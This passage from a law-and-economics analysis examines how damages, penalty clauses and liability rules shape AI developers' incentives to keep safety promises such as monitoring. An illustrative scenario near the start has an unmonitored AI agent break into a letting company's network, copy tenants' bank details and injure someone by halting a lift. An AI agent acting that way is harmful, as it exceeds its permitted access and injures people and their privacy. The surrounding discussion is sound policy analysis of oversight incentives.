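The worked example assumes a loss of exactly $100m. In a real case, a court can measure the loss after the breach, or a contract or statute can fix a sum beforehand. Measuring seems fairer because it is meant to repay each victim what it lost, though courts leave out several kinds of loss. Even exact measurement sometimes gives developers worse incentives than a fixed sum would.

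### Which losses courts compensate

Suppose a developer promises to monitor its tests but doesn't, and one of its agents breaks into the network of a company that lets thousands of flats. The agent copies tenants' bank details and stops a lift so abruptly that it injures someone. The landlord pays a security firm to clean its systems. Other landlords read about the attack and spend money tightening their own security. The agent could have reached a thousand more companies, and it was only by luck that it didn't.

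The injured tenant has the strongest claim, since negligence law covers medical bills, lost earnings and pain. Contract law covers less. According to Eric Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies: Foreseeability, Precaution, Causation and Mitigation*, the losses that courts cut back include emotional distress, losses that the victim cannot prove with reasonable certainty and losses that the other side could not ordinarily foresee. The foreseeability test can be strict. Avraham and Liu (2009), in *Private Information and the Option to Not Sue*, describe a Missouri case in which a passenger on a bus without a working lavatory had to use one at a station, fell on the stairs there and sued the bus company for breach of contract. The court held that the company could not have contemplated such an injury when it sold her the ticket.

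The security firm's bill is foreseeable, so a landlord that was the developer's customer would probably recover it. A landlord with no contract faces the rule against recovering purely economic loss, unless the agent damaged its property. The federal hacking statute counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, but the landlord would still have to show intentional access.

Tenants whose details the agent copied may get nothing in an American federal court unless somebody misuses those details. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse after a hack can itself count as damage. California lets residents claim roughly $100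 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when a business fails to secure certain records and thieves take them. The tenants would have to bring that claim against the landlord, who held the records.

Other landlords will struggle to recover what they spent on precautions. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists could not sue on the basis of money they had spent to avoid government surveillance that they feared but could not show was coming. California's courts have been more sympathetic to people who were exposed to a danger. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people who had drunk water contaminated with a tyre factory's toxic waste could claim for future medical tests, although they were not ill. A landlord whose passwords the agent had stolen could argue that it is in a similar position.

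The thousand companies that the agent happened to miss receive no compensation. A customer of the developer might argue that an unmonitored service is worth less than the monitored one it paid for, and claim the difference. A non-customer that was exposed to the risk but suffered no loss has no claim for damages.

### When an average is good enough

As Shavell found, basing damages on the average loss can give a developer the same incentive as basing them on the actual loss. Suppose the $100m loss in the worked example is the average of two equally likely losses, $40m and $160m. A developer that breaks its commitment and owes the causal share expects to pay $20m, whether the court always uses the average or works out which loss occurred.

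If the court had to spend $6m on experts to measure the loss in each case, the average yearly cost would be 0.6 × 0.3 × $6m, or about $1.1m, because 60% of developers have costs above the $20m cut-off and break the commitment. That is over a quarter of the $4m that the best damages rule is worth, and it would not change any developer's decision. Avraham and Liu summarise work by Kathryn Spier and by Kaplow and Shavell, which found that more accurate awards can lead to better precautions but can also push both sides to spend too much on proving the loss and make cases harder to settle.

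Measuring losses accurately improves precautions when the developer knows in advance whose losses are at stake. A developer that sells to both hospitals and video-game studios can choose different safeguards for each. If the award were a single average across all customers, the developer would take too little care with the hospitals and too much with the studios, so the award should at least use a separate average for each kind of customer.

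The average also has to be unbiased. Errors that cancel out over many cases don't harm incentives, but always leaving out certain kinds of loss, such as lost sales, lowers the cut-off.

### When the victim is glad of the breach

Avraham and Liu go further and argue that courts should ignore the actual loss even if they could measure it for free. In their model, a buyer and a seller agree on a price before either knows what performance will cost the seller or be worth to the buyer. Each then learns its own figure privately. The seller decides whether to perform, and if it doesn't, the buyer decides whether to sue. The court can establish the buyer's loss but not the seller's cost.

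In a simplified version with invented numbers, a bank agrees to pay a developer $4m for a year of monitoring. By the time the year starts, the monitoring is worth $8m to the bank, or only $2m if the bank has cut back its use of AI agents. The two values are equally likely, so the average is $5m.

Suppose the court always awards the loss the parties would have expected when they signed, which is $5m − $4m = $1m. A developer that performs earns $4m minus its costs, and one that doesn't perform pays $1m. The developer therefore performs whenever its costs are below $5m, the average value of the monitoring.

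Now suppose the court awards the actual loss. A bank that values the monitoring at $8m sues for $4m. A bank that values it at $2m is glad to escape paying $4m for it and does not sue, and no court would make it pay the developer for the favour. The developer therefore pays $4m half the time, or $2m on average, and performs whenever its costs are below $6m. When they lie between $5m and $6m, it provides monitoring that costs more than it is worth on average. In general, the seller's cut-off under actual damages is

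*E*(*v*) + the average of (*p* − *v*), counting cases where *v* ≥ *p* as zero,

where *v* is the value to the buyer, *E*(*v*) its average and *p* the price. Here that is $5m + ½ × $2m = $6m. It makes no difference if the bank pays in advance, because the court would then refund the price to a bank that was better off without the service.

Courts usually measure the loss after the breach, an approach that Avraham and Liu criticise. In one case they discuss, tenants walked out of a lease at $21,000 a year and the building stood empty for months. The landlord then found a new tenant at $27,000 a year, and the court awarded the landlord nothing. Avraham and Liu think the court should award the loss that was foreseeable at the start, whatever happened later.

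They also compare both rules with an order to perform. Such an order leaves some flexibility, since a buyer that no longer wants the service will not ask for one, and it sometimes does better than either kind of damages. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and values from 0 to 1.5, the two sides gain about 0.304 on average if the court orders performance and 0.281 under the fixed award. If the parties can renegotiate once the lawsuit has revealed the buyer's value, and suing costs nothing, the fixed award gives the best possible result. The seller then always breaks the contract at first, learns the value through disclosure, and offers to perform after all if that is worthwhile. When lawsuits are expensive, a fixed award is still better than actual damages, except in some cases under the English rule that the loser pays both sides' legal costs.

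This argument does not apply to strangers. The landlord in the earlier example never agreed to a price and has no reason to welcome an agent's attack. The option not to sue still matters to strangers, but it makes developers pay too little. Suppose half the victims of an attack lose $50,000 each, the other half lose $950,000 each, and suing costs each victim $100,000 in unrecoverable expenses. The victims with small losses do not sue, so the developer pays an average of $475,000 per victim when the average loss is $500,000. A fixed award of $500,000 would lead every victim to sue and correct the developer's incentive. It would also double the number of lawsuits and pay half the victims ten times what they lost.

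### What a menu of prices and liability reveals

Avraham and Liu assume that nobody has private information when the contract is signed. But a developer probably knows better than its customers what its safeguards will cost, and customers know more about what they stand to lose. Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, explain a model by Lars Stole (1992) in which the seller cannot tell how much each buyer values its product. The seller offers a menu of prices, each with a different level of liquidated damages if it fails to deliver. Buyers with the most to lose choose full compensation at a high price, and the others take less compensation at a lower price.

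The seller learns each buyer's value from the compensation it chooses and charges accordingly. But buyers who chose low compensation get less than their loss, so the seller breaks their contracts too often. Forcing the seller to compensate everyone in full would raise the price and drive some of these buyers away. Edlin and Schwartz conclude that which outcome is better depends on how many such buyers there are, which a court can rarely know.

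Stole's menu sorts buyers by value, but a buyer could use the same method to sort developers by cost. Suppose a city that would bear the whole $100m loss in the worked example offers developers two contracts. Under the first, the developer has no liability and no reason to install the safeguard. Under the second, the city pays an extra $20m and the developer is liable for all harm. A developer with a safeguard costing *c* million expects to spend *c* + 10 million under the second contract, so it accepts that contract only if *c* is 10 or less, and the city can infer from its choice whether the safeguard costs more than $10m.

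The right cut-off is $20m, however, and the city would have to pay an extra $30m to attract every developer below it. It would then gain nothing, because the loss it expects to avoid is also $30m. Offering an extra $20m saves the city the most, $2m a year on average. Developers gain another $1m, and the last $1m of the possible $4m is lost. The city gives up some worthwhile safeguards to get the others for less, just as Stole's seller gives up some efficient deliveries.

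A developer's choice from such a menu is weaker evidence of its costs than the arithmetic implies. A developer might accept liability because its safeguard is cheap, because it underestimates the danger, or because it could never pay $100m anyway. It might also worry that a court would later treat its acceptance as proof that the safeguard was cheap.

### The victim's own precautions

Fixed sums also preserve a victim's reason to protect itself, which full compensation can remove, as in the earlier example of the backups. Suppose an outsider in the worked example can spend $5m on precautions that reduce its loss from $100m to $80m. If the developer has dropped the safeguard, the chance of a loss is 30%, so the precautions save 0.30 × $20m = $6m on average and are worth buying. Under full compensation, the developer would get that saving instead of the outsider.

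If the outsider collects the same sum however much it loses, it keeps the $6m. The amount doesn't matter for this purpose:

| Award if a loss occurs | Outsider's expected position without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| The actual loss | 0 | −$5m |
| Nothing | −$30m | −$29m |
| A fixed $80m | −$6m | −$5m |
| A fixed $100m | 0 | +$1m |

Posner makes the same argument for contracts and adds that the amount does matter for the developer, so the award should reflect what a careful victim would have lost. If outsiders take the $5m precautions, a missing safeguard costs them $5m + 0.30 × $80m = $29m a year, compared with $10m when the safeguard is running, so the safeguard is worth $19m a year. If the developer expects to pay damages for 30% of breaches, an award of $63.3m would produce that $19m cut-off.

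The outsider also has to know that the safeguard is missing. If the developer has kept its commitment, the chance of a loss is only 10% and the precautions save $2m, so they aren't worth buying. An outsider that can't tell will buy them only if it is at least 75% sure that the developer has breached. A developer that conceals a breach therefore deprives outsiders of the chance to protect themselves cheaply.

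Contract law deals with part of this problem. Under the mitigation rule, a victim that learns of a breach but doesn't take reasonable steps to limit its loss recovers only what it would have lost if it had taken them. Posner points out that contract law has no equivalent rule requiring precautions before the breach. In theory, a developer could pay its customers, though not strangers, to take such precautions.

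### The rule against penalties

Parties may be unable to enforce a large fixed sum, because English and American courts have long refused to uphold sums they regard as penalties. Goetz and Scott, in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, trace the rule to the fifteenth century, when a borrower might sign a sealed bond for double the debt. If the creditor held the document, the borrower could repay the debt and still owe the whole bond. Judges stopped this, and later courts turned their remedy into a general rule.

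By the time Goetz and Scott wrote in 1977, American courts required an agreed sum to be a reasonable forecast of the harm, and the harm to be difficult to estimate. In practice, courts gave the parties more freedom to set the sum when the harm was harder to estimate. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, requires a sum that is reasonable in light of the "anticipated or actual harm" and the difficulty of proving it.

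Defenders of the rule say that a very large sum suggests fraud, pressure or a mistake. People also tend to be too confident that they will keep their promises. A promisor facing a huge penalty may perform even when performance costs far more than it is worth.

Goetz and Scott reply that the last problem is exaggerated, because a promisor can pay to be released. They also question whether large sums really overcompensate. A customer may have losses that it could never prove in court, and may have paid a higher price to insure against them. If the customer bargained fairly, a judge who strikes out the clause takes away protection it bought.

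Edlin and Schwartz also find the penalty rule odd because a court that orders a seller to perform threatens it with sanctions much larger than the buyer's loss, yet the parties may not make the same threat themselves. They argue that courts should look at the purpose of a clause rather than its size. A penalty can encourage investment that the two sides would otherwise neglect. It can also serve as a damages multiplier when a court often cannot tell whether the seller performed badly or the buyer was unlucky. But under the penalty rule, courts would probably not enforce a clause that quadrupled the ordinary award to make up for victims tracing only one harmful breach in four.

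The most serious economic argument for the rule is that a high cancellation fee can harm competitors outside the contract. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay an established developer $10m for a service that costs $6m to provide, and owes $4m if it cancels. A new competitor whose costs are $5m can win the customer by charging just under $6m. If the cancellation fee is $6m instead, the competitor has to charge less than $4m and stays out, although it could provide the service for $1m less than the established developer. Competitors with costs below $4m still enter, but the established developer collects an extra $2m at their expense and can share it with the customer through a lower price.

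In *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, Spier and Whinston (1995) show that the problem disappears if the parties can renegotiate but don't invest in their relationship. It returns when they do both, provided that the competitor has market power and courts cannot verify the seller's costs. If competitors price competitively, the damages that the parties agree on are efficient. The argument gives good reason to distrust heavy cancellation charges on AI companies' customers, but little reason to distrust a clause that makes the developer pay for switching off its monitors.

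### How large a sum will courts enforce?

English courts have relaxed their rule against penalty clauses. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. In a case decided with it, a motorist who overstayed in a free car park had to pay £85 because the charge helped keep spaces available, even though the operator had lost nothing.

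Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, applies this test to services in which people are supposed to check an AI system's work. Clients cannot see whether the checkers could catch a mistake. A provider can reassure them by promising to pay if an error gets through, but the payment has to exceed the loss because clients cannot always prove the error. In one example, they can prove it 85% of the time. If the checkers rely on the same AI model as the system they are checking, and 40% of errors go unnoticed for that reason, the chance of proof falls to 0.85 × 0.6 = 51%. The provider would then have to promise almost twice the loss.

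Bauer then assumes that judges will enforce such a sum only if they see a real interest behind it, and that this interest exists only where clients can rely on such promises. Expectations about the courts are therefore self-fulfilling. With figures chosen to represent England, the expected multiple rises to four if people expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, and falls to one if they expect less. A shock that leaves providers unable to back large promises, such as insurers' exclusion of generative AI from their policies in January 2026, could push the expected multiple below this threshold, and it would not recover when the insurance came back. In the model, American law allows no such extra sum, so the multiple stays at one.

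The calculation about proof is useful whatever courts do, but the rest is speculative. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted an interest in keeping human checkers capable, and the figures come from a few cases and assumptions rather than from data. Other plausible assumptions put the threshold anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2. A judge could also recognise the interest from the evidence about one contract, without asking whether the whole market works. Bauer declares two relevant interests, a compliance advisory firm that Bauer founded and runs and a practitioner's book by Bauer based partly on this research. Companies worried about whether courts will enforce their liability clauses are the natural customers for both.

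### Drafting a clause for an AI contract

The most useful choice the parties can make is which event triggers payment. If payment is due only when harm occurs, the customer must prove causation, and if many breaches go untraced, the sum needs a multiplier that a court may reject. A charge for each month without monitors avoids both problems. In the worked example, the lack of monitors adds $20m of expected loss a year, or about $1.7m a month, so a monthly charge of that size is a fair forecast of the harm. Some American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum when no loss followed, while others consider only what was reasonable when the parties signed. California's statute takes the second approach for business contracts, and the party challenging the clause must show that it was unreasonable.

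The charge gives the right incentive only if the customer discovers every unmonitored month. If it discovers only half, the sum has to double to $3.3m, which looks more like a penalty. Better access to logs therefore allows a smaller sum that is easier to defend. The contract should also require the developer to report a lapse at once, so that the customer can take precautions while they are still worth the money.

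If a contract sets the same sum for every breach, from a late report to a month without monitors, a court is more likely to call that sum a penalty. It is safer to set a separate sum for each promise and record how the parties estimated it. A customer who could suffer unusually large losses should tell the developer before signing, since a court might otherwise treat those losses as unforeseeable. Posner warns that a developer with market power may respond to this disclosure by raising its price.

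The parties also have to decide whether the sum is the customer's only remedy. If the contract doesn't say, American courts usually let the customer seek an order making the developer perform instead. Avraham and Liu (2006), in *Incomplete Contracts with Asymmetric Information*, work out when that right is worth having. Suppose a developer can pay $20m a year instead of running a safeguard that costs up to $50m. Developers that prefer to pay are those with costs above $20m, and their costs average $35m. The customer should keep the right to insist on the safeguard only if the safeguard's average value to it exceeds $35m, counting only the cases where that value is above $20m.

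Under English law a customer has a better chance of enforcing a sum above its likely loss. Bauer notes that German courts cannot use their ordinary statutory power to reduce a penalty that one business has negotiated with another. Customers should check just as carefully for sums that are too low, because the penalty rule does not stop a developer from capping its liability far below the harm, and courts generally enforce such caps in business contracts. If a bank negotiates $1.7m for each unmonitored month but then signs standard terms that cap the developer's total liability, it may be able to collect no more than the cap, which could be as low as a year's fees.

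## Checking what the damages do to safety spending

In the worked example, the developer decides only whether to run a safeguard. Real developers also decide how thoroughly to do what they promised, how to divide their safety budget, and whether to promise anything at all, and damages influence all of these decisions. Damages that are right for one safeguard can still waste money or make a developer's systems less safe overall, so whoever sets them needs to be able to spot these side effects.

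### Vague promises

A developer that promises "adequate" monitoring cannot be sure what a court will accept. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little, and works out when each happens.

In their model, a defendant chooses how far to go with conduct that benefits it and harms others. For a developer, this could be *x*, the percentage of sessions it leaves unmonitored. A higher *x* saves money but raises the expected harm, *L*(*x*). The developer knows only the probability, *F*(*x*), that a court will decide it left too many sessions unmonitored and make it pay for all the harm. If it is currently monitoring the amount that is best for society, its expected gain from monitoring slightly less is

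[1 − *F*(*x*)] *L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*) *L*(*x*),

where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability of liability rise with *x*. [1 − *F*]*L*′ is the extra harm that the developer expects to get away with, and *F*′*L* is what it loses by becoming more likely to pay. If the total is positive, the developer monitors too little. If it is negative, the developer monitors too much.

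Suppose that at the best level of monitoring, the expected harm is $10m, the chance of liability is 40%, and leaving another 1% of sessions unmonitored would add $0.5m of harm and save the developer $0.5m. The effect of damages on safety spending depends on how quickly the chance of liability rises as the developer monitors less.

| Rise in the chance of liability per extra 1% unmonitored | Extra expected damages, paying for all harm | Multiplier that corrects this | Extra expected damages, paying the causal share | Multiplier that corrects this |
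|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $0.3m | 1.67 | $0.2m | 2.5 |
| 5 percentage points | $0.7m | 0.71 | $0.2m | 2.5 |

When a promise is so vague that monitoring less barely changes the developer's chances in court, a cut in monitoring that saves the developer $0.5m costs it only $0.3m, so it monitors too little. When the promise is only slightly vague, the same cut costs it $0.7m, so it monitors too much. This excess monitoring adds to the overspending caused by charging a developer in breach for losses that would have happened anyway.

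Paying only the causal share removes the incentive to overspend, because a developer that barely misses the standard owes almost nothing. But it always leaves some incentive to underspend, because the court may find no breach. Calfee and Craswell show that dividing these damages by the probability of liability (1/0.4 = 2.5) corrects this exactly. Applying the same multiplier to full damages would always make them too high, and in the second row the court should reduce full damages.

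Courts will rarely know *F* or *F*′, but an outsider can look for other signs. A developer that overspends out of fear of a vague standard will pay for things that help in court more than they help safety, such as duplicate reviews and outside opinions on tests that its engineers already trust. It may also ask for a stricter rule if the rule is clear. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why large companies ask for such rules. When the law becomes less certain, a company gains almost nothing by adjusting its effort a little, but the higher chance that a regulator will disapprove hurts it directly.

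### Safety work that no promise covers

Damages for breach give a developer a reason to do the work it promised, but that work competes for staff and computing power with everything else that makes a system safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this problem with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to spend more time on what the tests cover. If this leaves less time for curiosity or clear speech, which the tests miss, pupils may end up worse off. They use this to explain why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives.

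Suppose a developer spends $4m a year on tests it has promised and $6m on an open-ended search for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Moving $2m from the search to the tests would prevent another $1m of harm that the promise covers but allow another $5m of harm that it doesn't, a net loss to society of $4m. A developer that pays only for breaking its testing promise would move the money, because its expected damages would fall by $1m. A damages multiplier of four would raise that saving to $4m. A developer liable for all the harm its systems cause would not move the money, provided that victims could trace the unlisted harm to it.

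The effect is weaker if the developer can hire more people instead of moving the ones it has. But experienced safety researchers are scarce, so extra work on a promised test probably takes some of their time away from other work.

A legislature could cause the same shift by granting immunity. Some proposals would protect AI companies from lawsuits if they publish certain information and let outsiders verify it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that such a safe harbour would greatly reduce the incentive to take any precaution it doesn't require. Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, found a similar weakness in American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. She found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may largely be for show.

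Damages may be shifting safety spending toward listed promises if a developer keeps those promises more reliably over time while a growing share of its accidents comes from risks the promises don't cover. Anthropic's first-year review fits part of this pattern, since it found that tests were almost on time but not always thorough. But no court was threatening the company with damages, and inexperience could explain the shortfall equally well.

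### Fewer and weaker promises

A developer that owes damages only for broken promises can avoid them by promising less. How much less it promises depends on what a promise is worth to it. Suppose the court in the worked example awards the causal share, so breaking the commitment costs the developer $20m on average, and the promise earns it $15m from customers who want a monitored system.

When the promise earns $15m, a developer whose safeguard costs $12m makes the promise, keeps it and gains $3m. If the safeguard costs $18m, the developer would lose $3m by making the promise and keeping it, and $5m by making it and breaking it. It therefore promises nothing and leaves the safeguard out, although the safeguard is worth $20m to society. The cut-off cost, above which developers leave the safeguard out, falls from $20m to $15m, and the efficiency loss is $0.25m. If the promise earned only $5m,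 the cut-off would be $5m and the loss $2.25m. Damages for breach cannot make a developer spend more on a safeguard than the promise earns. A duty that applied to every developer, whether or not it made a promise, would keep the cut-off at $20m.

Developers can also weaken the wording of their commitments and try to keep the sales. A company that says it "believes" in a precaution, or calls it an aspiration, may impress customers almost as much as one that commits to it, especially if customers cannot tell the difference. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project can help by pointing out the difference.

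A developer that withdraws a safety promise may still keep the practice. If it deletes its promise to monitor every session but goes on monitoring them, outsiders lose evidence and a possible legal claim, but they are no less safe for now.

### Finding out the cost before promising

Developers often make promises before they know what keeping them will cost, though they could find out first. *Information Acquisition and Damages for Breach of Contract* (Procaccia, 2008) examines how the rule for breach affects a seller's willingness to learn its costs in advance. In the model, the seller can pay a fixed amount to learn its production cost before it negotiates a contract. Otherwise, it learns the cost after signing and then decides whether to perform or pay damages.

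If the buyer sees the result of the study, the seller studies too little, whatever the damages are. Suppose a study would cost $2m and save the buyer and seller $3m in total, and the seller usually gets half of any gain from a deal. The study is then worth only $1.5m to the seller, so the seller won't pay for it.

The two sides also tend to choose the wrong damages rule. Procaccia proves that the better a rule works when nobody has studied the cost, the less reason it gives the seller to study it. By the time they negotiate, the seller has already decided whether to study the cost, so they pick the rule that works best without a study. They could agree in advance on a different rule to encourage the study, but both would later want to change it, and American courts let parties change a contract if both agree.

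Hidden results can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer agrees to monitor a hospital's AI agents for $6m. The service is worth $10m to the hospital if it first spends $2m adapting its systems. Monitoring will cost the developer either $1m or $15m, with equal probability. If the developer signs without a study and the cost turns out to be $15m, it breaks the contract and pays expectation damages of $10m − $6m = $4m. A study would have avoided this, so it is worth ½ × $4m = $2m to the developer. But it is worth only ½ × $2m = $1m to society, because it saves the $2m the hospital would otherwise waste. The developer would therefore pay $1.5m for a study worth $1m to society.

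Procaccia finds that when the seller can hide what it learns, expectation damages generally lead it to study too much if the damages rule matters only through its effect on performance and on the buyer's preparations. The seller also gains by revealing high costs to negotiate a higher price while staying silent about low ones, which moves money between the parties without creating value. Reliance damages, which repay only what the buyer spent preparing, can lead to too much study or too little. In the hospital example, reliance damages at the same price would make the study worth exactly $1m to the developer.

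Hidden information can also lead the parties to agree on damages that are too low. Suppose that full compensation would increase the expected payout to the buyer by $2m and create $1m of extra value, split evenly between the parties. The seller would accept the term for $1.5m, and a buyer who was certain that the seller had not studied its costs would pay up to $2.5m. But a seller who already knows its costs would sign only if it was going to perform, so it would never owe damages and the term would be worth nothing to the buyer. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller knows its costs will therefore pay only $1.25m. This is less than the seller would accept, so they agree on lower damages. A low liability cap in an AI contract may reflect this effect as well as the developer's bargaining power.

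Public promises have no negotiated price, but a developer still has an incentive to study its cost privately before promising. In the worked example, the developer will run the safeguard if it costs less than $20m and pay $20m in damages otherwise, so before it knows the cost, it can expect a promise to cost 0.4 × $10m + 0.6 × $20m = $16m. If the promise earns $18m, the developer promises and later makes the right decision about the safeguard. If it studies its cost first, it promises only when the cost is below $18m. Studying first is worth about $1.2m a year to the developer, but society loses the worthwhile safeguards that cost between $18m and $20m. Studying first does protect customers who would otherwise have relied on a promise that the developer was going to break.

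### Have developers weakened their promises because of liability?

In the most prominent case of a developer weakening its promises, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. California's SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, had taken effect less than two months earlier. The timing fits the theory that developers weaken their promises when those promises become enforceable.

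Other details fit less well. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1m per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of a pause. The new policy also added a promise of regular Risk Reports, which outsiders can easily check. A company worried mainly about penalties would be unlikely to volunteer such a promise. One worried about compensation might, because a late report rarely injures anyone, while a model it should have paused could cause enormous losses.

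Competition explains the wording better. Anthropic's new promise to delay development depends partly on whether competitors are close behind. In its October 2024 policy, before the rewrite, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

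Both clauses predate SB 53. Liability could still have influenced Anthropic's clause, since California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, which the governor vetoed a month later. But neither clause mentions the law, and both explicitly mention competitors.

Askell and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. Several companies may each prefer a safer industry, yet each has reason to hurry if the others do. They expect cooperation to be easier when a company has little to lose if the others don't reciprocate. A clause that releases a developer when its rivals have no safeguards reduces that potential loss, so it could make companies more willing to make a promise. Askell and colleagues also cite research on technology races suggesting that a company with a large lead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, which is consistent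 with Anthropic tying its promise to its lead.

Experience is another possible explanation. Anthropic first published the policy in 2023, and by 2026 it knew much more about what its promises would cost. A company that found its early promises expensive might narrow them even if it expected no lawsuit.

OpenAI is better evidence that liability has an effect, because it has one framework written for the new laws and another that predates them. According to Not For Private Gain, the one written for the laws is weaker. The company faced the same competitors under both, so competition alone does not explain the difference. But the laws cover a narrower set of duties, and a lawyer would naturally write a compliance document to match them. After the attack on Hugging Face, with California's attorney general already investigating, OpenAI published more specific rules for monitoring its training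 runs, so legal pressure can accompany stronger promises, at least after a public failure.

Clauses about rivals also make breach harder to prove. A developer that relaxed its safeguards can reply that a competitor had none, and a claimant would then have to investigate two companies' private records. OpenAI's framework requires the company to announce such a change when it makes it, and a court could reasonably refuse this defence to any developer that had not done so.

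### Passing liability down the supply chain

Most people use advanced models through another company's product, and the developer can raise its prices to cover what it expects to pay in damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. The developer decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

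Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. Part of this cost is unavoidable, because even a perfectly trained model makes some mistakes. The rest falls as the developer and the firms invest more. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit sold as

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the production cost plus the unavoidable accident cost, *b* is the size of the avoidable part, and *k* and *n* are the amounts of safety data that the firm and the developer collect. The parameter ρ measures how well the developer's data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly accidents fall with more data.

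Without regulation, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm but it receives only part of that benefit through fees. Higher fines for accidents increase *b*, raise total safety investment and lower profits.

Making the developer liable as well has two effects. In the model, investment depends on *S* × *b*, where *S* is the margin between the most that customers would pay and the unavoidable costs. New liability adds an avoidable amount, *b*ₚ, and an unavoidable amount, *a*ₚ, which changes the product to

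(*S* − *a*ₚ) × (*b* + *b*ₚ).

If *S* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.04, then *S* × *b* = 0.020. If the new liability adds 0.01 of avoidable cost and 0.02 of unavoidable cost, *S* × *b* rises to 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024, and investment rises. If it adds only 0.001 of avoidable cost and 0.05 of unavoidable cost, *S* × *b* falls to about 0.018. Investment then falls because the AI product sells less, which gives both sides less reason to make it safer. Total harm might still fall, because people would use the product less.

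This gives courts a reason to prefer the causal share for everyday mistakes. Damages for harm the developer could have prevented add mostly to *b*, while damages for every accident also add to *a*.

Tsoy also considers a regulator that moves existing liability from the firms to the developer without adding any. The developer raises its fees to match, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profits change. If a travel agency expects to pay $1m a year for its chatbot's errors and a court moves $0.6m of this to the developer, the agency will pay about $0.6m more in fees. If fees rise after a court ruling but safety work doesn't change, that is a sign that the ruling only moved existing liability.

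The model covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes, and assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement. Tsoy acknowledges that a similar model by Laufer and colleagues, with one developer and one firm, gave a less encouraging result, in which weak safety regulation reduced investment. Both models are theoretical, so they can show which effects are possible but not how large they are.

Suppliers can leave the market instead of passing liability on. In the early 1990s, patients injured by jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of Teflon to the manufacturer. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Congress gave them protection from liability in 1998. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and finds that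 innovation in implants fell sharply. A small developer whose model ends up in medical or industrial products might also stop selling to those markets. A large developer that earns most of its revenue from selling access to its models could hardly do so.

### Evidence from experiments and other industries

In *An Experimental Comparison of Reliance Levels under Alternative Breach Remedies*, Sloof, Leuven and colleagues (2003) used laboratory experiments to test two reasons why someone who relies on a contract might invest too much in it. Damages insure the investment if the other side leaves, and a larger investment can increase the damages enough to stop the other side from leaving. Participants did not overinvest when the damages were fixed in advance. Under expectation damages they behaved as if they were insured, and under reliance damages both motives affected them.

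This supports the theory that fixed sums preserve a victim's incentives. In AI contracts, it applies to customers, such as a bank that builds a service around a developer's monitors. It provides little evidence about how much the developer will spend on safety, and a company with lawyers and a budget process may respond differently from an individual in a laboratory.

Another experiment is relevant to Procaccia's claim that parties often choose the wrong rule. Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2007), in *On the Importance of Default Breach Remedies*, found that the default rule, which applies when a contract doesn't specify a remedy, affects the outcome even though in theory the parties could replace it. Participants often ended up with the default because they disagreed about which contract was best, not because they were biased towards it. The ordinary law of damages may therefore matter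 even to customers who are free to negotiate something better.

Customers may also be unwilling to rely on a promise that the developer can pay to break. Engel and Freund, in *Behaviorally Efficient Remedies*, compared contracts that guaranteed performance with contracts that offered only damages. They designed the experiment so that anger at deliberate promise-breaking could not affect the result. People who wanted the item strongly enough traded less when performance was not guaranteed. This suggests that damages alone may deter the customers who care most about a safeguard.

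Studies of real industries are more informative about companies. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (2011), Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari examined highway contracts in California. For some projects between 2003 and 2008, the state asked contractors to bid a number of days as well as a price, and charged them for each day they were late. Contractors finished these projects 30–40% faster than similar projects with ordinary contracts, and the benefit to drivers exceeded the extra cost. Using daily records from Minnesota, Lewis and Bajari later found that contractors changed their pace of work when unexpected problems affected their progress.

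These results are encouraging for clauses that charge a developer for each unmonitored month, because companies respond strongly to a known price for something both sides can count. But a customer may not discover that a monitor was off, whereas anyone can see whether a road is open. The finding on speed also doesn't cover how the contractors treated less visible parts of the work, where the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe would appear.

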